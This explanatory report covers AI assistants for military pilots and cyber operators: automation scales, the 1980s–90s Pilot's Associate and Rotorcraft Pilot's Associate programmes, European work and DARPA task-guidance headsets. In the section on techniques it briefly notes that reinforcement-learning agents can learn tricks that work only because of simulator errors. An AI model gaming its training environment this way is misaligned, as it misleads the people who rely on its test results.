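# AI assistants for military pilots and cyber operators: how human-machine teaming works and how well it is proven

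## What pilots and cyber operators do, and what teaming with a machine means

In human-machine teaming, a person and a machine share a task, and each adjusts to what the other does. Armed forces began to work on it for aircraft in the 1980s and now want it for their computer networks too. The machine is usually an AI assistant, which is software that informs, advises or acts for an operator who remains responsible for the task. In a cockpit, an assistant might point out a threat, find the right checklist or direct an uncrewed wingman, a combat drone that flies with a crewed aircraft. On a network, it might sort alerts or carry out part of an investigation for a cyber operator, a member of a military unit that defends networks, hunts for intruders or conducts operations on an adversary's networks.

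Too much information is the common complaint. On 1 December 2026 Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer in the US Air Force, spoke of a mental load "literally overwhelming the ability of our operators", as Trevithick (2026) reported in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*. (CCA, or Collaborative Combat Aircraft, is the Air Force's name for its uncrewed wingmen.)

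### A minute in the cockpit

A pilot's tasks traditionally fall into four groups: aviate, navigate, communicate and manage systems (Hamann, Kneffel and colleagues, 2026, *Examining physiological parameters of mental workload in the cockpit*). In combat, pilots must also deal with an enemy.

On the night of 27 March 2025, two American F-16 pilots, Lt. Col. William Parks and Maj. Michael Blea, were leaving Yemen after a strike when Houthi forces fired on them. They had 15 to 20 seconds of warning, Parks says in *Life or Death Over Yemen* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2026). He saw a white light almost directly below, recognised a missile and turned hard into it, a last resort that he hoped would make it overshoot. It passed under his left wing. Another missed the nose of Blea's jet by about 30 feet. The Houthis fired six missiles at the pair in about 15 minutes. The evasive turns burned fuel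 the pilots needed to get home, so while dodging missiles they also had to monitor their fuel and keep moving towards safety, until a tanker crew flew closer to meet them.

Human-factors researchers split such work into four functions: noticing, interpreting, choosing and acting. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* (Midwood, 2026) calls them information acquisition, analysis, decision selection and action implementation. Software could in principle have helped Parks with all four. It could have spotted the launch, worked out which jet the missile was chasing, proposed a turn, and released decoys or flown the turn itself. Noticing would have been the hard part, because the Houthis kept their radars off until a missile was ready and, Parks believes, tracked the jets largely by eye and infrared. A warning system that works by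 detecting radar has little to detect in such an ambush. Software looks better suited to fuel calculations, because hard turns and stress can both impair the working memory that a pilot needs for arithmetic, according to Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation*.

Most of a flight is less violent, but the pilot is still busy. Chan and colleagues describe a pilot who combines readings from radar, infrared sensors, electronic-warfare equipment and data links, talks on several radio networks, and must stay ready to fly by hand if the automation fails. F-35 pilots report that the hard part is absorbing all the information and knowing where to look at the right time. The problem is hard to see from outside because the aircraft may stay under control while the pilot's understanding of the fight falls out of date.

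### An hour on a network

The US defence department's job description, DoD Cyber Exchange's *Network Analyst*, lists the analyst's tasks as searching network traffic for anomalies, assessing and mitigating intrusions, and writing the rules that raise alerts. Analysts at the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) protect more than 2.4 million users, according to DISA's *Disciplined analysis drives comprehensive cyber defense*.

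Civilian security operations centres publish better figures than military ones, and the work is similar. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes three tiers of analyst. The first sorts incoming alerts, the second investigates incidents, and the third hunts for hidden intruders and examines the traces they leave. Large companies' monitoring systems take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day. At the centre studied in *SherAgent* (2026), filtering still left hundreds of serious alerts a day for people to investigate, each taking 10 to 20 minutes.

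An analyst can therefore investigate three to six alerts an hour. For example, a rule might flag a workstation that contacted an unfamiliar server. The analyst pulls the logs, looks for the same pattern on other machines, tries to tell a careless user from an intruder, then closes the alert, escalates it or disconnects the machine. At 15 minutes each, three hundred such alerts take 75 hours, more than nine full shifts. Much of that time is spent on false alarms. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a 2023 survey by the security vendor Vectra AI in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them, and called 83% false. Vectra sells alert-sorting products, so it has a commercial interest in such numbers, but the *SherAgent* figures support the same conclusion.

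Military hunting is further complicated because the US Army's Cyber Protection Teams search for adversaries on other organizations' networks and have to work through the local administrators. C4ISRNET's *A peek inside Army cyber protection teams* (2017) quotes a member of an exercise who expected no owner to hand over "the keys to the kingdom". In *Optimizing Cyber Protection Team (CPT) Operations*, Wleklinski, Logan and colleagues also blame a rigid process in which the assignment of tasks and their execution fall out of step. Faster analysis would neither give the teams more access nor fix that process.

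### How far the two jobs resemble each other

An obvious difference between the two jobs is how much time they allow, but it does not always hold. Parks had seconds to act. In the investigations that Kutscher (2026) summarises in *M-Trends 2026* for Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days in 2025, and for 122 days in espionage cases. But the median time between one criminal group's break-in and its hand-off to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds. The first group now often installs the second group's tools in advance, and the damage may not follow that quickly. Pilots also sometimes have more time. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), one pilot contrasted failures that a crew can work through in half an hour with those that leave no time to work anything out.

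A network produces far more data than anyone could look at, so an analyst sees only what the filters let through. A fighter pilot's displays also condense data, but the pilot can still check some of it by looking outside, as Parks did.

Errors in the air mostly cannot be undone. Miller and Dorneich (2006), in *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition*, note that a pilot who errs in manoeuvring or firing a weapon can die, or end a career, at once. An analyst who wrongly disconnects a computer can usually reconnect it. Missing an intruder is harder to reverse, because stolen files cannot be taken back and ransomware groups now delete the backups that would allow recovery. Analysts are rarely in physical danger, but one who defends a submarine's network is aboard the vessel under attack. Conklin and colleagues sketch such a sailor, who watches the combat systems and also a security display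 for nearly a thousand networked devices, where a hidden intruder's tools appear in the same list as an outdated printer.

Methods therefore carry over only in part. Research on workload and trust applies fairly well to both jobs, because both need filtering and both operators must judge when to believe the software. However, the two jobs need different forms of help. An analyst can read a page of evidence, whereas Midwood suggests that under combat time pressure a recommendation, its reason, a confidence level and the next action may be more useful than an exhaustive explanation. Feedback also differs. Blea knew within seconds that his turn had worked, but an analyst who closes a genuine alert may hear nothing for months, and so learns slowly how far to rely on the software that ranked it low. Simulators are useful for training and testing aviation software because an aircraft obeys the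 same equations every day, while over half the alerts in the *SherAgent* data had no precedent.

### Assistants, associates and agents

"Assistant" is the broad term. An associate system is an assistant that tracks the operator's goals, covers most of the job and can take some initiative. The term "associate" dates from the US Air Force's Pilot's Associate programme of the 1980s, and Miller and Dorneich recall that its builders deliberately chose it over "assistant", "drone" and "coach". They wanted software with some authority to start its own actions, or even interrupt the pilot, but always to serve the pilot's goals. An agent is an AI system that takes a sequence of actions towards a goal without a command for each one. Even software that only collects logs is an agent if it chooses its own steps.

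The usual measure of initiative is a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces it. The scale has no level for software that only provides information, so the shorter version below adds one.

| Step | What the software does | Level on the 1978 scale | The operator's position |
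|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Shows or explains what is happening | None | Does everything else |
| Recommend | Offers options, narrows them down or picks one | 2 to 4 | Chooses and acts |
| Act on approval | Carries out its suggestion once the operator agrees | 5 | In the loop |
| Act unless vetoed | Leaves a limited time for a veto, then goes ahead | 6 | On the loop |
| Act unasked | Goes ahead, and reports afterwards or not at all | 7 to 10 | On the loop at first, shut out by level 10 |

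A person in the loop approves each action, while a person on the loop watches and can intervene. Suppose an F-16 carried software that could detect a missile launch and release decoys. With the pilot in the loop, the software would propose releasing them and wait for a button press, which would use up part of the 15 seconds available. With the pilot on the loop, it would release them at once unless the pilot stopped it. On a network, similar software might propose isolating a computer that looks infected, and an analyst in the loop would first check that the computer wasn't running something vital. With an analyst on the loop, the software would isolate the computer itself, and the analyst would reconnect it if that was a mistake. Commands have not settled where each arrangement belongs. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the command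 was still "constantly refining" human oversight of AI in October 2026.

A system can be at different steps for different functions. For instance, it might detect threats without being asked but act only with approval. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to using a single scale because it implies that more automation must mean less human control. Gao and colleagues describe the alternative, in which designers rate automation and human control separately. Software that isolates computers by itself but lets an analyst undo any action with one command would score high on both.

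### What happens to the operator

Workload is the mental and physical effort a task demands. Researchers often measure it with a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Hamann and colleagues point out that tasks that are too easy also lead to errors and slow reactions, because people disengage.

Situation awareness is an operator's understanding of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. An assistant can reduce it by doing the work from which the operator would have learned those things.

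Trust calibration is how closely operators' reliance on a system matches its reliability in a given situation. Operators who trust a good system too little leave it unused. Too much trust leads to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss a problem the machine doesn't report even when other evidence shows it. Experiments on trust try to provoke both undertrust and overtrust.

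### The techniques inside

A language model is an AI that learns from a very large amount of text, mainly by predicting the next word, and can answer questions and summarise. It can also act if it is given tools, meaning permission to run searches or commands. Most of the newer agents work this way. A language model's wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones, which is its weakness for military use.

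Retrieval-augmented generation is a partial remedy. A language model using this method answers from passages retrieved from approved documents. The software splits the manuals into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question the same way, then gives the model the question and the passages whose numbers are closest to it. *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (Dantas, 2026) describes a tool of this kind, built to run without any outside connection. Three Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots rated its answers to five tactical questions, and the average ratings for three different language models ranged from 4.00 to 4.40 out of 5. The main weakness was the relevance of the retrieved passages. This matters more than the good averages, because a model that uses the wrong page of a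 manual can give a wrong answer and still cite a source for it.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, usually in simulation, rewarding it for good outcomes. To learn air combat, a program flies a simulated fighter, gaining points for getting behind an opponent and losing them for hitting the ground. Over a great many attempts, it comes to favour the actions that led to points. It can also learn tricks that work only because of errors in the simulator.

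### Readiness and money

Engineers grade a technology's maturity on nine technology readiness levels, which NASA devised and defence ministries adopted. At level 1 researchers have observed the basic principles, at 2 they have an application in mind, and at 3 experiments show that the critical part of the application can work. At 4 the components work together in a laboratory, and at 5 they do so in a realistic setting. At 6 a prototype of the system works in a realistic setting, and at 7 it works in an operational one, such as an aircraft in flight. At 8 the finished system has passed its tests, and at 9 it has succeeded on real missions. Dantas's tool, which was tested with three pilots and five questions, would be at about level 4. The levels don't measure how well people and the system work as a team, so a system can reach level 7 before anyone has shown that crews do better with it.

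In the United States, funding comes from DARPA (the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research), the armed services' laboratories and, increasingly, the cyber commands. US Cyber Command requested $5 million for its "AI for Cyber Operations" effort in fiscal 2026 and $138 million in fiscal 2027, according to *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026). France funds such work through its defence procurement agency, the DGA, and Britain through the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). Both countries have long funded it. France's Copilote Electronique and Britain's Cognitive Cockpit are on Miller and Dorneich's list of associate programmes, which together had cost at least $240 million worldwide by 2006.

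### Teammate or tool

Researchers disagree about whether a machine can be a "teammate" at all. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* that machines must now act as "effective teammates rather than mere tools". Under one widely used definition, which Gao and colleagues take from the psychologist Thomas O'Neill, people must see the machine as an independent entity with considerable freedom to decide, and its role and theirs must depend on each other. Midwood sets a harder test. The machine must be capable, but each side must also be able to predict the other, the person must be able to direct the machine, and both need explicit roles and training.

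Shneiderman thinks the teammate metaphor is a hazard, because designers who picture a colleague may build something that people cannot control. Many pilots would agree, including one in *Beyond Recommendations* who wanted AI kept to supporting tasks and said, "The human is the master in the system." Most builders of associate systems had already learned not to give the software an overt personality, because crews disliked it. Gao and colleagues look for a middle position, in which the machine is a teammate under human leadership. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) likewise want people to keep the final decision in fields such as aviation, for ethical and legal reasons and because agents handle unfamiliar situations badly.

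A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and others, cited by Gao and colleagues, found that human-AI teams did not, on average, outperform the better of the human or the AI working alone. Gains appeared more in creating content than in making decisions, and pilots and analysts mostly make decisions. The experiments predate today's models and cover many kinds of task, so they can't establish how a particular cockpit system would perform, but anyone who assumes that a team will outperform its best member needs to provide evidence.

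The definition at the start of this section is less strict than O'Neill's or Midwood's. It requires each side to adjust to the other and leaves authority with the person. Dantas's question-answering tool still barely meets it, because the tool has no information about what the pilot is trying to do. Associate systems were an attempt to provide that information.

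## Working out what the crew intends and arranging the cockpit

To offer help without being asked, software must estimate what the crew is trying to do. This is called intent estimation, and it draws on the crew's actions, the mission plan and outside events. A helicopter pilot who suddenly leaves the planned route may be dodging gunfire or following a new order, and each calls for different displays. A good estimate lets the software show the information the current task requires and remove the rest, but a bad one may hide something the pilot wanted.

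### The Air Force's Pilot's Associate

Miller and Dorneich trace the idea to work that Reising published in 1978. It grew into a large programme because DARPA wanted money for computing research. According to a history by the Good Science Project, a group that studies how science gets its funding, DARPA's director Robert Cooper thought a "technology base" would mean little to politicians unless they knew what it was for. The agency therefore built its pitch for the Strategic Computing Initiative, which started in 1983, around three military applications, including an assistant for fighter pilots. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, thought it foolish to promise particular machines so early.

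Lockheed and McDonnell Aircraft began work in 1986, Lockheed on air-to-air missions and McDonnell on attacks against ground targets. Sources differ on the cost. The Good Science Project reports that DARPA awarded $13.2 million and $8.8 million, and that each company was willing to pay half the development costs because it hoped for an advantage in the competition to build the Advanced Tactical Fighter. If both companies paid half, the total would be $44 million. Miller and Dorneich put each of the two awards at about $40 million.

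The software was a set of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. *Pilot's Associate* (Banks and Lizza, 1991) describes two that assessed the situation and the aircraft's condition, two that planned, and one that interacted with the pilot. In simulation in March 1988, Lockheed's version handled a stuck fuel valve, replanned a mission, advised on evasive action and released flares. It needed 180 minutes of computing for 30 minutes of flight. This did not alarm DARPA, because its planners expected small computers to be fast enough by 1993.

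A less expected problem was that the expert systems sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice, because each had its own objective. Lockheed's engineers responded with a "plan and goal graph", which links a pilot's possible goals to plans for achieving them. The software could then infer a probable goal from the pilot's actions and give advice that fitted it.

Both teams had completed full simulated missions by 1991, but the associate never entered service. It still could not recognise certain manoeuvres and predict where the aircraft would end up. The Good Science Project quotes Banks and Lizza as saying that research had not gone far enough in areas including reasoning with uncertain data, modelling pilots, and verifying that such a system works.

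### The Army's version, step by step

Merkel (1987), in *Rotorcraft Applications of DARPA's Pilot's Associate*, had already considered a helicopter version, and the US Army paid for one. The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, for a two-pilot attack and scout helicopter, cost about $80 million and was the Army's largest research and development programme for much of its life. The contract more likely dates from 1993 than from 1995, the year Miller and Dorneich give, because its number belongs to the 1993 series and Lopez, in *Flight International*, counted six years of development up to the 1999 flight tests.

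Miller and Hannen (1999), two of its developers at Honeywell and Boeing, give the fullest account in *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface*. They point out that helicopter crews train thoroughly in set procedures and that the crews' tasks are fairly well scripted, which makes it easier for software to tell which task they are on.

The helicopter's sensors, radios and targeting aids were advanced for their time, but each did a single job regardless of what the crew wanted. The associate made them work together. Its data fusion module merged reports from the helicopter's sensors and outside sources into one picture, so that a tank detected twice would appear only once. A situation assessment module then determined what this picture meant for the mission, while another module monitored the helicopter for faults. Six software planners used the results to suggest routes, protective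 measures, attacks and reconnaissance, and to manage the radios and sensors.

Information about the crew came from the task network, a model of every task the crew could perform in the aircraft, with alternative ways of doing each. Every mission had its own version, prepared before take-off. Each task had start and end conditions; reaching a waypoint, for instance, might end one task and start the next. The software checked these conditions against the pilots' actions and the state of the world to keep a running list of tasks that were under way, finished or due.

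The intent estimator handled cases where crews departed from the plan. It compared their actions with the network and with stored templates of behaviour. When the actions fitted another task better than the planned one, it changed the network to match. It deduced intent from controls, events and plans, without heart-rate or brain sensors.

The last module, the Cockpit Information Manager, arranged the cockpit. Whenever the list of active tasks changed, it went through four steps:

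1. It assigned each task to the pilot, the copilot or the automation, using only combinations that the crew had approved.
2. It looked up the information each task required and matched it to pages, symbols and sounds, starting with the most important tasks.
3. It estimated the workload that the arrangement would put on each pilot.
4. It scored the arrangement, with penalties for missing information, for instability and for anything the pilots would not expect.

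The program kept looking for a higher-scoring arrangement until time ran out, then sent the best one it had found to the screens. The crew usually saw no change. The penalties were important because a program that looked only for the ideal display would reshuffle the screens constantly, and pilots would lose time finding things.

### Two minutes with an unexpected threat

Miller and Hannen illustrate this with a scene lasting about two minutes. A crew is flying towards the area it must reconnoitre when the sensors detect an enemy who was not in the plan. The detection activates a task named "actions on contact", which the network has held in reserve. Sensors may miss a soldier with a rifle, so the intent estimator then has to infer the contact from the crew's behaviour, such as a burst of evasive flying, a weapon swinging round and talk on the radio.

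The new task requires the crew to manoeuvre to be hard to detect, scan the area, and send headquarters a short "spot report" on the enemy. The crew might have approved three ways of handling the report: the copilot does it, the automation prepares it for the copilot's approval, or the automation prepares and sends it on its own. The software chooses among these by weighing any preference the crew has stated against the work each option would save.

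Meanwhile, the displays change so that each pilot's three screens generally show a sensor page, a map and a flight page. On the map, symbols for the threat and the range of its weapons replace routes and other navigation symbols. The map also zooms in from a wide view of the way ahead to the ground around the enemy.

The crew then decides to attack. The intent estimator infers this from their actions, and a weapons page may replace the copilot's flight page. The targeting equipment recommends a firing position and explains it with nine scores in a pop-up window. The window normally opens at the lower right of the map, but it opens elsewhere if it would cover important targets.

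Changing the screens without a command saves a crew under fire a lot of button-pressing, but it happens when a confused pilot would be in the most danger. So the designers added a feature that earlier associates lacked. Each pilot had four small lit buttons that showed the software's current estimate of the mission phase, the pilot's main task, the copilot's main task and the associate's own main task. A pilot who disagreed could press a button and correct the estimate.

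### The simulator trial of 1998

In February and March 1998, eight pilots, in four crews, tested the associate in Boeing's simulator at Mesa, Arizona. Each pilot first had about 25 hours of training over two weeks. Each crew then flew 14 short scenarios and four full missions of an hour or more, half of them with the associate and half without. People played the headquarters, the artillery and the wingmen. Crews flying without the associate kept the advanced sensors, radios and targeting aids, so the trial measured what the associate added to a modern cockpit.

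Mean workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire was 57 points without the associate and 46 with it. Miller and Hannen report F(1,6)=11.524 for this difference. F compares the difference between the two conditions with the variation among the pilots, and in a test this size a value above about 6 would be unusual if the associate had no effect. Time pressure fell most, from 62 to 46. Across four kinds of mission, the pilots also rated themselves over half a point more effective with the associate on a five-point scale, but the associate made no reliable difference to their ratings on the NASA-TLX performance item.

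The developers set a target of 3.5 out of 5 for the usefulness of each of the four display functions (choosing pages, choosing symbols, placing windows and setting the map). Three functions met the target, and the developers later listed window placement and map control for improvement. Pilots said they overrode or corrected the software somewhere between "seldom" and "now and then".

Intent estimation scored 4.15, or "frequently", for recognising actions on contact when it should. False triggers scored 2.40, again between "seldom" and "now and then". These happened when a crew meant to carry on past a threat but the software set up the cockpit to deal with it. The pilots tolerated this, and all eight left every display function on during the full missions, although they could have switched any of them off. Miller and Hannen suggest that predictability and the four buttons helped. The pilots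 rated the buttons 4.0 to 4.4 for usefulness.

The workload result is encouraging, but the evidence for it is weak. The two pilots in a crew flew the same missions together, so their scores are not fully independent, and in that sense the trial had four participants, not eight. The pilots knew which system they were flying, and the developers ran the test. Nearly everything Miller and Hannen report is opinion, since they were still analysing the performance data. The 11 points also cannot be credited to intent estimation, which worked for only one task, actions on contact, and was switched on and off together with the planners and the rest of the associate. Automatic task allocation, which should save the most work because it takes whole jobs off the crew, was not in the trial because time and money had run out.

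### In the air

The associate first flew on 2 October 1998, in a prototype Apache Longbow. The two-hour flight mostly tested the modified helicopter, which hovered, flew sideways and reached 155 knots (Boeing, 1998). Boeing (1999) said that the prototype had logged more than 90 hours by the following July, and that the associate still needed more tests before the Army could field it. In October Boeing (1999) reported that two months of flying at the Army's Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona had ended, with more than 91 sorties, and 44 demonstration flights in July and August.

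None of these announcements compares crews with and without the associate. Boeing's engineers presented the details at specialist conferences, in Benes and Robertson, *Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate Test Approach and Results for Boeing Simulation*, and Robertson, *Flight Demonstration of an Associate System*. When Miller and Dorneich looked back in 2006, they cited the number of flights as evidence of extensive testing but used the simulator study as evidence of lower workload. Flying a prototype earns about level 7 on the readiness scale, but the evidence that the associate helped crews still came from four crews in a simulator.

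### What the developers concluded about authority

Miller and Dorneich present their lessons as personal opinion, though Miller had by then spent 17 years on such systems. They hold that an associate can't save work without taking away some direct control, so designers should decide carefully which control the pilot loses. Many pilots would not use an associate in realistic settings unless they could at least override it. There was a moral reason too: a pilot who answers for what the aircraft does must have the final say over it. (The laws of war add their own demands.)

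In most associate programmes, pilots set the limits before the mission by authorising particular behaviours. The Army's buttons went further by letting pilots tell the software in flight that they were not going to attack and that it should stop helping them to. An off switch alone is a crude safeguard because it removes the good help along with the bad. Miller and Dorneich also suggest warning the pilot before a display changes, asking for approval, or providing a quick way back to the previous screen.

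Their other advice is about building an associate. Several companies usually shared the work, and managers were tempted to let each finish its own module and join them at the end. That rarely worked, because a good plan is worthless if the sensor picture behind it is wrong or if it reaches the pilot too late to read. The pilot's interface typically got 5% of the effort or less, although every fault elsewhere showed up there. Pilots' first ideas about how they wanted to work with an associate also often changed once they had briefly used a real one.

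### Why no complete associate entered service

The Army planned to use it. Lopez reported plans to install it in 218 older Apaches from 2007 as part of a rebuild, and interest in using it in the new Comanche helicopter and a command version of the Black Hawk. Aviation Week's *Apache Tests Power* said the Army and Boeing thought it was ready for operational aircraft. In November 2004, StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* still described the Army as ready to put it into Apaches. But no complete associate is known to have entered service in any military aircraft, including the Apache.

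Slow computers were a real obstacle in 1988, but they can't explain what happened after 1999, because the Army's associate had by then run in a flying helicopter. Pilots' resistance is also a weak explanation. Miller and Dorneich recall "conservative, mistrusting and risk-adverse pilots", but the eight in the trial kept the software on, though they had 25 hours of training with it and were not under fire.

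The difficulty of verification is a more plausible explanation. The cockpit arrangement depended on the active tasks, the sensor data and what the software had inferred about the crew, which allowed so many combinations that a hundred successful flights would test only a few of them. Banks and Lizza complained in 1991 that verification methods were missing, and thirty years later German researchers gave certification as a reason for staying in the simulator, as described below. But no published Army decision cites verification as the reason, so the evidence is circumstantial.

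Money and timing probably mattered as much. Lockheed and McDonnell had shared the cost of the Pilot's Associate because they wanted the Advanced Tactical Fighter contract, and the Air Force chose the winner in April 1991, just as the project was fading. The Army cancelled the Comanche in 2004. An associate that works across the whole cockpit also needs new processors and links to almost every other system, so it can be added only during a major upgrade, where it has to compete with other additions for space.

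Parts of an associate are easier to adopt than a complete one. Miller and Dorneich cite a claim by ISX, a company in the field, that associate technology was going into the F-22, and they list several Army projects that reused the helicopter work. They call Microsoft's "infamous" Office Assistant, the paper clip known as Clippy, the most fully deployed associate. It used similar methods to guess what its users were trying to do.

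### Germany, Britain and France

Germany has Europe's longest-running line of work in this area. *The Crew Assistant Military Aircraft (CAMA)* describes a prototype meant to work out the crew's goals and intent for itself. Axel Schulte's institute at the Bundeswehr University Munich has continued this approach. *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews* (Brand and Schulte, 2021) applies it in an associate for transport helicopter crews who also direct several drones.

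This associate compares what the crew is doing with what the plan requires, looking for neglected tasks, upcoming peaks in workload and sudden dangers. It only points out the problem if the pilots can cope, simplifies the task if they can't, and takes a task over only when the risk is high. In one simulated flight, a pilot lifting a heavily loaded helicopter out of a landing zone as enemy troops approached had not done the after-take-off checklist, which includes switching on the electronic defences. The software estimated that the pilot was already overloaded and completed the checklist itself.

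The difference from the American approach matters when a crew departs from the plan, whether deliberately or by mistake. If the software treats every departure as a new intention, it will arrange the cockpit around mistakes too. Treating a late task as forgotten will catch the mistake, but it will also trigger repeated reminders when the crew dropped the task on purpose.

Brand and Schulte reviewed 45 interventions with the military pilots who had experienced them. The pilots felt supported in 84% of cases and found the type of help appropriate in 93%, but they clearly understood which type they were getting in only 78%. Brand and Schulte also report that the software prevented the loss of the helicopter several times, for example by lowering the landing gear at the last moment. The study had a small sample of pilots and no comparison with flights without the associate. It used a simulator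 because installing such a system in a real aircraft is very expensive, or impossible for certification reasons. By 2021 Brand was working at HAT.tec, a company in the same Munich suburb as the university.

According to Miller and Dorneich, Britain's Cognitive Cockpit added physiological sensing to the associate idea and had led to further research at the defence company QinetiQ by 2005. It has no known successor in service.

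France returned to the subject with Man-Machine Teaming. The procurement agency, the DGA, awarded the contract on 18 December 2017, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation, and the armed forces minister, Florence Parly, presented the programme the following March. Shephard Media's *French DGA launches PEA MMT* reported that it would last three years, with Dassault Aviation leading and Thales handling sensors and the link between crew and machine. The aim was a "cognitive air system" that could estimate its operators' state, predict their intentions and share out work accordingly, which is close to what the Pilot's Associate was supposed to do. Thales promised in *Launch of the Man-Machine Teaming advanced study programme* to keep the human in the decision loop throughout.

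The American programmes each set out to build one complete associate, whereas the French programme, Man-Machine Teaming, paid for many small studies by start-ups, laboratories and established firms. Nineteen were under way by the end of 2018 and 19 more from November 2019, according to Dassault Aviation's *Human-machine interface*. A virtual assistant and smart cockpit was one of six topics. The results were meant for later versions of the Rafale fighter and for the planned New Generation Fighter. Small studies are cheaper to abandon, but they leave the job of making the parts work together until later, and that is where Miller and Dorneich saw associates go wrong.

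Dassault and Thales signed a partnership on "controlled and supervised AI" in November 2025 (Dassault Aviation, 2025). On 22 September 2026, Dassault said it had flight-tested two AI algorithms on the Rafale, one of its own and one developed with Thales. The company calls them mature enough to be "eligible for future Rafale upgrades" (Satam, 2026, *Dassault Tests Rafale with New AI Technologies for Crew Support*). The next major version, the F5, is supposed to include AI functions that reduce the crew's workload (Guillot, 2026, *Dassault Aviation a testé deux IA souveraines à bord du Rafale*). According to the Greek magazine ΠΤΗΣΗ (2026, *Γαλλία — Δύο αλγόριθμοι τεχνητής νοημοσύνης πέταξαν με Rafale*), the algorithms did not yet have a contract or certification and were not yet in operational aircraft.

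The flights show that French cockpit AI has moved beyond the laboratory. The same two companies ran Man-Machine Teaming, so the algorithms may well be based on its work, but Dassault has not disclosed what they do or how it tested them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether either algorithm estimates the crew's intent or helps the crew fly better.

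## Guiding crews through tasks and sensing their workload

The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate worked out what its crew was doing from the controls, the plan and outside events. In 2021 DARPA's Perceptually-enabled Task Guidance programme invited researchers to build assistants that watch the user instead. The user wears a headset with cameras, microphones and a see-through display. Software compares the user's actions with a checklist, points out errors and prompts the next step. Some teams also measured blood oxygen in the user's forehead, hoping to learn when the user needed more or less help.

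### What DARPA wanted

DARPA's *Perceptually-enabled Task Guidance (PTG)* (2021), a call for proposals, sought assistants for physical jobs done by mechanics, medics and pilots. The assistant had to learn each job from material made for people, such as checklists, illustrated manuals and training videos, without engineers programming it by hand. It then had to match what the camera and microphone picked up to the steps of the job. It would answer questions like "what do I do next?", warn users who skipped or botched a step, and guide beginners through unfamiliar tasks. It also had to estimate what the user already knew and was paying attention to, because constant advice on familiar steps is a nuisance.

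DARPA planned to spend about $40 million over four years, none of it on new headsets or sensors. It set targets for error recognition using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when software misses real errors or raises false alarms. A system that catches three-quarters of the errors and is right in three-quarters of its warnings scores 0.75. DARPA wanted a higher score, first on one task and then on five tasks with their steps mixed together. In later tests, military specialists would wear the headset, and the goals would be faster work, fewer errors and acceptance by these users.

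### Cooking first

Research teams began with cooking, for which a large collection of labelled first-person video already existed. MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluated their prototypes independently. The teams demonstrated them at MIT in November, probably in 2022 going by DARPA's schedule. The evaluators then spent four weeks making pinwheels (a rolled snack), pour-over coffee and mug cakes, with some deliberate mistakes. They also tried the systems in poor light.

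Marianne DeAngelus, a senior staff member at the laboratory, called the results on error recognition "mixed". No prototype did best overall, and no error was caught by every prototype. She thought combining the teams' approaches might help, since the prototypes had failed in different places.

That was about four years ago, and a newer civilian assistant does better. In *RegulAR* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 12 people made scrambled eggs or scented candles while wearing a consumer headset. A language model first converts the instructions into a graph of which steps depend on which. Every five seconds, a second model examines recent pictures from the headset, and the software checks its answer against the graph. F1 was between 0.76 and 0.81 for each of four kinds of error, just above the level DARPA had asked for, although the tasks were different.

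Ye and colleagues also ran the same image model without the graph. Its F1 for detecting skipped steps was only 0.32, mainly because it raised 45 false alarms. It repeatedly prompted one participant to add milk that was already in the bowl, and the participant ended up with watery eggs. So part of the improvement comes from keeping an explicit record of what the user has done, not only from better vision. Timing is still a weakness. Six of the 12 users complained of delays, and some prompts arrived too late.

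### OCARINA and the Black Hawk

Northrop Grumman took on the version for pilots. Breaking Defense (2022) reported that the company would work with the University of Central Florida on the Operator and Context Adaptive Reasoning Intuitive Assistant (OCARINA) for crews of the UH-60 Black Hawk, the US Army's main utility helicopter. Northrop told FlightGlobal that simple cockpit warnings, such as a sound that signals the crew to climb, often fail because people concentrating on something else do not notice them. An assistant that can estimate what a pilot has perceived might choose a more effective way to alert the pilot.

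*Using Mixed Reality and Artificial Intelligence for Complex Task Guidance* (Williamson, Powell and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated Black Hawk cockpit the team built. The user sits in front of touchscreens and sees the rest of the cockpit through a headset. The simulation includes a preflight checklist of about 250 steps, followed by a flight with up to three emergencies. In one, an engine fails and the co-pilot has 30 seconds to complete two steps before the helicopter crashes.

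OCARINA stores the cockpit manual as a network of facts and actions, including what must be true before each action and what changes after it. Given a goal such as recovering from the engine failure, a planner searches for the shortest series of actions that reaches it from the cockpit's current state, and recalculates as that state changes. The headset then marks the next control with an arrow, an outline or a semi-transparent "ghost hand". If the user does something that belongs to no active procedure, the software counts it as an error. Novices see the cues all the time, but experts see them only when the software has detected an error or predicts one.

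The planner provides most of the guidance without a language model. A separate language model answers spoken questions and can reword a step for a pilot who is stuck.

The job was easier in the simulator than in the kitchen because the touchscreens reported every button press directly to the software, whereas the kitchen prototypes had to recognise a spoon or a tortilla on video. A real Black Hawk would have to report its switch positions in the same way, or the assistant would again depend on its cameras.

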